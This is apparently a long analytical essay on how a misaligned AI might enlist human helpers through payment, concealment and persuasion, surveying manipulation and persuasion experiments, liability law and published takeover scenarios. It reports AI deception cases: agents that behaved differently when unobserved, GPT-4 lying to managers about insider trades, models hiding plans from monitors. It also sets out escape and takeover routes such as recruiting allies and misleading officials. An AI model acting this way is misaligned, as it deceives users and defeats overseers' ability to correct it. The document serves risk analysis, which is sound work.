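Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, came close to testing how much secrecy matters. They had 488 people ask an AI for advice while it secretly pushed a harmful view, such as taking high risks with money. For 238 of them, a warning appeared after the AI's third reply, and labels then marked each manipulative passage and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve. People who saw no warning moved 15.3 points towards the AI's view on a 100-point scale. Those who saw the warning and labels moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less. Secrecy seems to account for much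 of the AI's influence, but the labels also taught people about the tactics, so revealing the aim does not explain the whole difference.

Before each reply, the AI recorded which tactic it was about to use, and the warnings took their labels from that record, an advantage they would lack outside the laboratory. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to spot the tactics from the conversation alone, it agreed with human readers barely more often than chance. The human readers agreed only moderately with each other.

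All these experiments deal with small harms because researchers aren't allowed to cause large ones. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which Smith and colleagues built on, ruled out illegal and extreme requests and at the end told every participant about the hidden aim. Nobody has tested how many people would unknowingly help with something disastrous. People might be more careful when more is at stake, but a task with disastrous effects can look as dull to the person doing it as turning a knob at Oak Ridge.

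### What AI systems hide from their developers

In these tests, people gave the AI its secret aim, but a misaligned AI would have an aim of its own and would have to hide it from its developers, who can retrain it or switch it off. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the risk of severe harm from deception by Google DeepMind's models was low because the models had limited situational awareness, meaning they understood little about what they were and what circumstances they were in.

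That reassurance holds only while models have that limitation, and they have become much more capable since. A safety test is of little use if a model can recognise it and conceal what it can do. Big Think describes an early example that Peter Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected with Goldstein and others. In a study of simulated evolution, the experimenter measured how fast AI agents copied themselves in a test environment and removed any that did so too quickly. This produced agents that copied themselves slowly during the test and quickly when nobody was observing them. The agents did not need to understand the test, because the experimenter's selection favoured any that happened to behave this way.

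Drivers slow down near speed cameras they can see, so the speeds those cameras record are a poor guide to how fast people usually drive. Similarly, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. The suspicion does not show that the model would behave worse elsewhere, because many tests look artificial and a well-behaved model could notice that too.

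Models also sometimes misrepresent their own work. In another experiment that Big Think describes, researchers had GPT-4 make simulated investments under heavy pressure to perform. They gave it an insider tip and told it that insider trading was illegal. GPT-4 traded on such tips in about three out of four cases, then lied to its managers about what it had done. Once it had lied, it maintained the lie nine times out of ten. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers designed the situation to tempt it, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models lie in ordinary work.

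None of this shows an AI hiding a plan to take power. A model whose training rewarded it for seeming to succeed might lie about a trade without any further aim. But the lie still misleads anyone who relies on the model's report, and the same habit would help an AI that did have such a plan.

The evidence may also become harder to collect. In 2023 the testers could read GPT-4's decision to lie in its written reasoning, but a model that could plan a lie without writing the plan down would leave no such record. Investigators would then have to judge it by its behaviour, which a misaligned system has good reason to keep normal until it can take over.

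### Who is guilty when the helper knows nothing?

Under English law's long-standing innocent-agent principle, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves, and the unknowing person is not guilty. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child but did not convict his wife, who didn't know about the poison.

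The principle assumes that there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. Krook describes a user who tells an AI agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people to register the company and run the meetings. The user never intended a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The AI cannot be guilty because the law does not treat it as a person with intentions. The hired people are guilty only if they knew what was going on, so it's possible that nobody has committed a crime even though somebody has lost money.

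Krook works through five such scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired helper would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. Krook counts ten that depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine in which the party escapes liability. That count overstates the liability gap because five of the nine are for the AI, and a victim has no one to hold liable only if all the humans escape liability too.

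A court can convict helpers of assisting a crime only if they knew its essential facts, but deliberately not asking may count as knowing. Helpers may also get more than their share of the blame. Krook points out that when the user is anonymous, the hired helper may be the only human the police can identify. Similarly, in Kuala Lumpur, the two women stood trial alone while the suspected organisers were out of reach.

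Krook proposes several changes to the law:

- Users and hired workers would face strict liability, which means liability without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge.
- Knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards would become an offence for users.
- Developers would answer as companies for poor safety systems, and would face strict liability for harm to society as a whole.

Krook also expects courts to develop a duty of care that would require hired workers to take reasonable steps to check suspicious requests, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money. Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, because a user could start another copy as soon as a court had punished the first.

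Strict liability seems too harsh for low-level workers. A courier with a sealed parcel has no practical way to learn what it is for, so the threat of punishment would mostly discourage honest couriers. A duty to ask reasonable questions is fairer and might work better, because a plan that depends on nobody asking becomes riskier if even a few people ask. None of these penalties would deter an AI that expected to end up above the law, so they could work only by making its owners, developers and helpers more careful.

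### Making AI identify itself

Some governments require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design their AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one, unless this is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses that use AI with consumers to disclose this when a consumer clearly asks.

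The TaskRabbit worker did ask, but Utah's rule might not have helped him, because he was selling his work and was not a consumer. The European rule is broader. A company whose agent hired people under the name Mary Brown would struggle to argue that they obviously knew the agent was an AI.

These rules bind companies, and a misaligned AI acting without its company's knowledge would have no reason to follow them. They could still help by making honest disclosure normal, so that a customer who refused to disclose this information would look suspicious. A hiring site could also check who is behind each account. This would not depend on the AI telling the truth, though an AI could get around the check by paying someone to lend their name. Krook discusses proposals to tie every AI agent to an identified human or company that would answer for its actions.

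Telling people that they are talking to an AI also doesn't reveal its purpose or intentions. The people in the Hidden Agenda tests knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and some of them still ran its code.

### How long a deception can last

The more people an AI deceives, and the longer it needs them, the more chances they have to find out. Suppose it has 50 unwitting helpers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance in any week of noticing something wrong and getting the authorities to take it seriously. Over a year, the helpers work a total of 2,600 weeks, so the chance that at least one of them exposes the plan is 1 − 0.9999²⁶⁰⁰, or about 23 percent. Over three years it rises to about 54 percent. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that helpers notice things independently. Helpers who shared their suspicions would find out sooner, while an AI that spotted those suspicions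 early might be able to allay them.

Deceived people may keep helping after they learn the truth. At the end of their experiment, Smith and colleagues told all the participants that the AI had manipulated them and what its goal had been. Those who had received no warnings then rated their intention to act on at least some of its advice at 3.63 out of 7, down from 4.24. This is a small drop for people who had just learned that their adviser was working against them. Some may have reasonably judged that parts of the advice were still good. Little was also at stake, and we would expect a bigger change in people who discovered that they had been helping an AI seize a power grid.

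The people who had seen warnings during the conversation started lower, at 3.23, and fell to 2.81. On this evidence, telling people early has more effect than telling them afterwards, perhaps because they have not yet made up their minds. But even after clear warnings, fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged the AI about its motives.

For some tasks, deception succeeds even if the people deceived later learn the truth. If Aisyah and Huong were telling the truth, they would have refused to touch the liquid had they known what it was, but Kim was dead before they could find out. An AI could similarly deceive someone into a single decisive act, such as an official signing an order that the AI will not allow anyone to reverse. Running a power station is different because the staff have to keep coming to work, and they may stop if they learn whom they have been working for.

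## Persuading people, and what it adds to money and concealment

Staff at a power station might walk out if they learned they were working for a misaligned AI. Staff who thought the AI deserved to be in charge would already know who they were working for, and would have a reason to stay.

### What a convinced helper offers

Belief in a cause can keep people loyal for years with little reward. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who leaked atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project, was a communist who thought the Soviet Union should have them. He passed on information for most of the 1940s and took almost no money. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985. He paid cash for a $540,000 house, and his spending, which far exceeded his salary, helped investigators catch him. An unpaid helper has no unexplained income for investigators to find. But believers can change their minds, and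 by the time Fuchs confessed in 1950, he had come to doubt Soviet policy.

Believers also act without instructions. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was a conscious being with rights. He introduced it to a lawyer and published conversations with it, and Google dismissed him. Nothing suggests that LaMDA had a plan, and it had no money to offer. But Lemoine spoke to a newspaper, which would have ruined a plan that depended on secrecy.

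Some of what an AI might want has to happen in public. If a law allowed AI systems to own property and sue in court, an AI would no longer need human owners and officers, but a parliament would have to debate the law, and opponents would explain publicly what it did. Some legislators might vote for it for commercial reasons, without thinking that AI deserves anything. In a secret ballot, someone who buys a vote cannot check how the seller voted, so keeping the law in force through several elections would be easier if many voters thought it was right.

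### How far one conversation moves an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by nearly 12 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

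Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5. Almost 30 percent of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate. But the falsehoods may not explain the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not increase its effect.

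Instructing a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The instruction slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4 but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 percentage points. The first experiment also compared AI with political advertising. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower state-resident fees at state colleges rose by 20 percentage points after a chat and by 13.5 after a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time.

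Chatbots shift firmly held views less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,300 people. Support shifted by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is small but more than political advertising usually achieves. The team that ran the experiment also found effects of 10 points or more on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. In Canada and Poland, about one person in ten named a different choice when asked how they would vote that day, according to David Rand, a senior author quoted in The Star's *Studies* (2025). These were stated intentions, and nobody checked how people actually voted.

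It is hard to say which of these topics AI rule would resemble. Few people have a settled view on whether an AI should own property, so most might be as easy to persuade on that as the voters in Massachusetts were. But many would have strong feelings about handing their government over to an AI.

Some of these shifts, as in Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, may reflect new beliefs about what a policy would do rather than a change in values.

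### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are good at persuasion. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

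| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

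The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People were poor at noticing false claims. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

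### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained in the American election study. Hackenburg and colleagues did the longest follow-up, contacting participants from the contest with the debaters and canvassers again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

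A single conversation might therefore be enough to win a vote next week, but it would not keep a technician loyal through years of risk. An AI that talks to someone every day could keep repeating its case. Researchers do not yet know whether repetition would preserve the effect, increase it or just annoy people.

### From opinions to actions

Many people hold opinions they never act on. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the campaign. Some first talked to an AI that argued for the petition, and others to one that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed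 by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Both groups had the same chance to sign. The Hidden Agenda tests lacked such a comparison.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions most but raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, the least of any strategy. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act, raised it by 23.7 points.

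These correlations rest on few data points, and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, so the experiments could have missed a modest link. The correlations also compare strategies rather than individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did. If the same is true of riskier acts, an AI looking for active helpers would do better to search for sympathisers than to argue with opponents.

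AI can also get people to give money. In the last of the experiments with professional persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another pound about four and a half months later, neither the conversations with Claude nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. In a separate study, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant effect on donations to a campaign.

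All these acts were legal and required little sacrifice. Nobody risked losing a job or going to prison, as a technician would by connecting a secret server, so the experiments are weak evidence of how many people would take such a risk.

### Why small averages can mislead

An average shift of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by 1.9 points, or that one person in fifty moved by 95 points and nobody else moved. The two may have much the same effect on an election, but the second is far more useful to an AI that needs a few devoted helpers. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If an AI could turn one in 100,000 of them into a devoted follower (an invented rate), it would have 5,000 followers among 500 million users. But they would be whoever happened to be susceptible, and probably not the administrator of the data centre it wanted.

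Modest effects could also build up across a society. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI propaganda to progress slowly, defences to improve and people's collective ability to work out what is true to decline somewhat, but he did not expect the world to be driven insane. Even that could matter if the keenest users of such tools were already committed to a cause. A political movement might use one to strengthen its own members' beliefs, and then to persuade recruits. The movement's aims would then spread whether or not the AI had any of its own.

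*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that an AI would not need to be far more persuasive than humans. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took control of states with human abilities alone. An AI could advise a range of ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. Once one of them ruled a country, he could order its people to build whatever the AI needed. The essay gives two replies to the objection that such men were lucky to live in unstable times. The first is that an AI could wait for a crisis, and that AI may cause one by putting many people out of work. The second is that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, so their success cannot have been pure luck.

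That last argument is weak. Nearly every dictator wanted power, but we can't infer from this how often people who seek power get it, just as we can't infer the odds of winning a lottery from the fact that every winner bought a ticket. Dictators also paid, deceived and threatened people, so their careers are poor evidence about persuasion alone. The example of the AI's chosen politician has the same problem, because someone who accepts secret advice in order to win office is taking a form of payment and may not think that AI should rule.

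The essay's other main example is "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that some people develop during long conversations with chatbots. Some of these people have ruined their lives and gained only a belief that they were historically important. According to the essay, they are probably more mentally ill than average, but more capable models are likely to affect others too. Even if that is right, a deluded person would be a poor choice for careful or secret work.

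The heads of AI companies would be much more valuable converts, because they could give a misaligned system influence over code that runs almost everywhere and access to nearly a billion users. The essay argues that they would be easy to win over, because they expect AI to turn out well and are biased in favour of what they helped to build. It bases this on impressions of two executives' characters. An AI would most need such a leader to believe that it is safe. If the AI is misaligned, that belief about its intentions is false, and winning the leader over would be deception, even if it felt to the leader like genuine agreement.

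### Trust that an AI earns by being useful

A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, says that a salesman is the wrong picture of persuasion. It describes a busy politician whose AI has given excellent advice for a long time. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. A think-tank report and emails from voters seem to support this, but the AI wrote or selected most of this material. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI supplies the weakest ones it can find.

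A good record can make an AI's accusation much more believable. Suppose the politician would normally put the chance that this adviser is disloyal at 5 percent, and an AI that has judged such questions correctly 99 percent of the time says the adviser is disloyal. By Bayes' rule, which combines a starting estimate with new evidence, the chance of disloyalty is then (0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84 percent. If the AI had been right only 90 percent of the time, the chance would be about 32 percent.

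The calculation goes wrong if the AI has been waiting to lie. Its record would then come from questions on which it had no reason to mislead anyone, and would be weak evidence about its answer to the one question on which it did. The politician could allow for this only by suspecting that the AI had aims of its own. The essay argues that such suspicion puts politicians at a disadvantage, because those who check everything will work more slowly than rivals who don't.

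Human advisers also have biases and hidden interests, and governments have survived them. If a military adviser exaggerates threats, the minister learns to ask someone else. The essay's scenario becomes more dangerous when the same AI also advises the minister's staff and summarises the reports that might contradict it. By then the minister is deferring to the AI on most questions, and its control over what the minister reads matters more than its skill at arguing.

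In this example the AI gives the politician one false belief about one adviser and never asks the politician to accept AI rule, so by the definitions used here it deceives the politician without persuading anyone. But trust could also make people easier to persuade, as it might with the manager who has followed an AI's advice on stock for years.

The essay suggests letting rival AI systems check one another's claims and report lies to people. It also advises governments against letting every copy of a system share one large memory, because that would help the copies keep a false story consistent. Neither measure would help much if the systems worked together, and even an honest rival could leave the politician unsure which system to believe.

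### Reasons to doubt extreme persuasion

In the experiments, researchers paid participants for their attention. In ordinary life, an AI would have to compete for it with work, family and everything else on a phone, and most people can leave the conversation when a chatbot starts talking about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may be least willing to sit through the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best. This is less of a problem for an assistant that people already consult all day, so the argument about trust is harder to dismiss than the one about propaganda.

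People also resist persuasion when they suspect a motive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade you seems to be a weaker defence. Participants in the election experiments knew the chatbots were trying to persuade them, and the chatbots still shifted their views (Nature Asia, 2025). An AI that argued for its own right to power would obviously stand to gain, so people would probably resist it as they would a chatbot they thought was biased. It could avoid some of this resistance by getting people to make the argument for it.

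There may also be a low limit on how persuasive anyone can be. A chess champion beats a beginner almost every time, but the elite debaters moved opinions by less than twice as much as random members of the public. A comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution has long shaped people to persuade one another but not to do mathematics, so AI may find it harder to surpass them at persuasion. The AI's 13 points show that the debaters had not reached the limit, at least in writing. But if the AI's advantage comes from making more claims per minute, that advantage should shrink as people run out of time to read them.

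Few politicians have risen to power repeatedly in different countries or under different systems, which suggests that circumstances matter at least as much as talent. An AI could try in many places at once, but societies adapt, and newspapers, rival politicians and other AI systems would have more chances to notice what it was doing.

### Finding allies

An AI may not need to change anyone's mind if enough people already want to help it. Some thinkers have long welcomed the idea that machines will replace us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that people should prepare for a succession from humanity to AI rather than fear it. Neither has proposed helping a misaligned system seize power. But someone with a cruder version of their view might help one, like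 the volunteer who collects parts for an AI, and the AI would only have to find that person.

People tell chatbots what they think about work, politics and AI itself, so an AI system with access to those conversations could look for sympathisers with little effort and without revealing why. The petition results suggest that a short conversation can be enough to get sympathetic people to act, at least when the act is easy.

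People who grow attached to an AI can become another kind of ally. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o acted together, in public and without pay. In another comment on the essay, a reader imagines several talented people attached to a likeable AI, which is not necessarily very clever. On their own initiative, they might improve it, introduce it to politicians or discredit its critics. The AI would serve mainly as a go-between they all trusted. But the same reader had noticed few young engineers and security experts, whose skills would be most useful, among people in love with chatbots. This is one person's impression, and tastes in chatbots may change as the products do.

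A user who is attached to a chatbot and wants to free it is an ally the chatbot found rather than persuaded only if their conversations did not create that wish. The experiments measure persuasion, so they provide little evidence of how many allies a chatbot could find without persuading anyone.

Relying on volunteers also carries risks for a misaligned AI. People who want AI to replace humanity often say so in public, which makes them easy for the police to watch and for an undercover officer to imitate. They also have ideas about what a worthy successor would be like. Someone who hopes that wise and happy machines will follow us might stop helping if they learned that the AI didn't care about wisdom or happiness, so the AI would often have to deceive its volunteers too.

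## What published risk assessments assume about persuasion

Published accounts of AI takeover rarely include volunteers who want AI to rule. The people who help the AI usually want money, don't know who they are working for, or think they are using a safe product. Most writers say little about why these people help, and much more about whether an AI would seek power and what it could invent. They tend to assume that finding helpers would be relatively easy.

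Published risk assessments use "persuasion" for different things, which makes their claims about it hard to compare. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, complains in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that he has heard people use the word for an AI that sabotages a company by doing its research badly, for cybercrime, for AI companions that win people's affection, and for talking strangers into things. The first two need not involve anyone's convictions. So when we read that an AI would persuade someone, we have to check what that person does and why.

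### One helper in a laboratory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, describes a plan that needs only one helper. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI much smarter than people gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that multiply using sunlight and air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

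The helper does not know that an AI is involved. Yudkowsky writes "persuades", but the helper only has to agree to mix some liquids. A fee and a plausible story would be enough, and in another passage he mentions only payment. He lists as a separate danger an AI that understands people well enough to operate them like machines through any two-way channel. The laboratory plan does not require such an extreme form of influence.

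Yudkowsky calls the plan a lower bound, since a real AI might find something better. Critics used to object that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict how proteins fold, but he notes that this objection has become rarer since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. He doesn't defend the assumption that the AI could find a helper, and probably doesn't need to, because laboratories often handle samples for customers they have never met. The plan depends much more on the microscopic factory working at the first attempt. An AI that could work out less in advance would need more human help, because years of failed experiments would require staff, premises and supplies, and would give its helpers time to become suspicious.

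Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable escapes its company's control, gets money and uses people for physical work. It later releases an engineered disease, and people give AI systems more computers because they need treatments for it. Sable relies first on payment and deception, then on people's dependence on AI. The book gives more support than *AGI Ruin* does for the part of the plan that relies on people, including the real case of the investor who sent bitcoin to the chatbot Truth Terminal. But he knew he was giving money to a chatbot, so the case is better evidence that an AI can get money than that it can keep a dangerous plan secret.

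### Allies for millions of copies

In 2022 Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people. He used Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed to train and run a human-level AI. By those estimates, a developer that had just trained one could use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

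Holden Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation and making people less informed. Under this definition, persuasion could help an AI defeat people, but manipulating them would not itself count as defeat.

The copies' main weakness is that people could switch off the computers they run on. Karnofsky therefore expects them to want a headquarters that nobody could easily shut down. To acquire it, they might recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises of good treatment once the AI had won. The allies would make money from the copies' inventions and business advice and rent servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only a human business. The copies might also manage without allies, either by hiding their work on their own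 company's servers behind faked results or by defending some territory with military drones they already operated.

Human help is optional in this account, and persuasion is only one way to get it. The promises are a form of payment and the threats are coercion, while manipulation could include changing someone's convictions. Karnofsky gives these as examples. He doesn't explain why an ally would trust a promise that no court could enforce after the AI had won. He also assumes the copies would work together against people. If they didn't, one AI could expose another's allies.

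Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few AI systems. A single system would then have to break into some servers and find a few people willing to rent more. Allies would matter most at the start, before the AI had the income to pay for everything else.

### Where people come into Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave a probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, which makes it easier to see how much of the argument depends on human help.

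| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, will be much easier to build than safe ones | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
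| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounded to 5. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. After the progress of the past few years, the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain would raise the product to 9.9 percent with the other four unchanged. Carlsmith warned against putting much weight on any single figure, and found that his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent.

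None of the six premises requires persuasion. The definition behind the first premise lists it with scientific research, engineering and strategy as examples of abilities that could make a system powerful. To meet the definition, a system needs to beat the best humans at only some of these tasks.

Carlsmith returns to persuasion when he discusses how a system might gain power once people are using it. He describes eleven factors, including hacking, money, secrecy, automated factories and human labour. He says a system could get human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. His examples of persuasion are highly optimised content, deception, and moral or ideological appeals. By this report's definitions, only the appeals are clearly persuasion, and a forged work order would be deception. Broader social influence is a separate factor, which includes swaying public debate, lobbying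 and backing political candidates.

If we learned that no AI could ever change anyone's convictions, it would make more sense to lower the probability of the fifth premise than to add a seventh, "the AI persuades people". Lowering the fifth from 40 to 30 percent, for instance, would bring the total down to 3.9 percent. Adding a seventh at 50 percent would halve the total to 2.6 percent, but it would wrongly treat persuasion as necessary, since an AI could still pay or deceive people. Both adjustments are invented, but the second shows how adding a premise can make a risk look smaller than it is.

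Carlsmith was aware of a similar problem. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower its overall probability. He rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admitted that he was already used to the first version. Persuasion doesn't appear in the shorter version either.

He doesn't assume that human labour would be easy to get. He included the list partly to show that a system could seek power and fail. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that people would stop even a trillion-dollar disaster from growing into a complete loss of human power. He also thought an AI might gain power largely by selling useful goods and services, in which case many of its helpers would be customers.

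### Staff and officials who hand over control

In two other accounts, the most important helpers are the people responsible for controlling the AI. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do almost any job possible on a computer. People rate its work, and Alex learns that misleading them sometimes earns a higher rating. It behaves well while Magma can still catch and retrain it. Magma then uses many copies of Alex for research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow, and the copies can then take control.

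Magma's staff give Alex computers, data and authority because its work is excellent and it seems safe. Alex doesn't have to bribe them or convince them that it deserves power. Cotra argues in detail that Magma's training method would reward deception, but says much less about how copies of Alex would carry out the takeover. Her conclusion also depends on the assumptions that Magma is racing to build powerful AI, relies on this training method throughout and takes only basic safety measures.

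*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives politics a larger role. Staff at an American company find evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee in charge keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, handles politics better than any human and gains authority over more and more of the government and economy. People who lose their jobs receive generous payments. In 2030, when robots can do people's work, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

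*AI 2027* gives an AI's ability to influence people one of the largest roles among these accounts. Even so, Agent-5 influences officials mainly by convincing them that it is loyal, which is false, so this is deception. The payments keep the public content, and fear of China accounts for much of the remaining cooperation. The two endings also split at the committee's decision about Agent-4, before Agent-5 exists, so Agent-5's political skill can't explain why the committee kept going.

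The scenario is invented, so it doesn't test whether officials would really behave like this. In the other ending, the committee slows down and replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can monitor. Readers who find the first ending more believable probably do so because of what they already believe about governments and competition.

### RAND's four requirements

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, came closest to making persuasion a necessary step. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humans. They tested this against nuclear war, disease and climate change, asking only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

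They concluded that the world's nuclear weapons, more than 12,000 of them, would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which are much more powerful greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide, could also make the whole planet too hot for people.

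Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective that required it
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people

They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. They also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

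The third requirement combines getting help with hiding the plan but omits payment, which matters in the gas plan. The AI would need many chemical workers, who could do the job for ordinary wages without thinking that humanity should die. Very few people would make the gases if they knew the purpose, since the plan would kill them and their families too, so concealment would be much more useful than any argument for extinction. The requirement is reasonable if "persuade" includes hiring and misleading people, but the team's own example suggests that changing their convictions isn't necessary.

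RAND's full report predicted that the plan involving disease would require widespread, capable robots. Critics replied that an AI could hire or convince people to do the work, and suggested it could get the money by hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges.

The critics' main objection was that a conqueror doesn't have to kill everyone. German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam in May 1940, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered almost immediately. An AI that won control this way could decide later what to do with the survivors. The comparison leaves out a lot, because Germany had already invaded and was threatening to bomb more cities. But the occupation is also relevant, because the Germans governed largely through the existing Dutch civil service, and most officials stayed in their posts without becoming Nazis.

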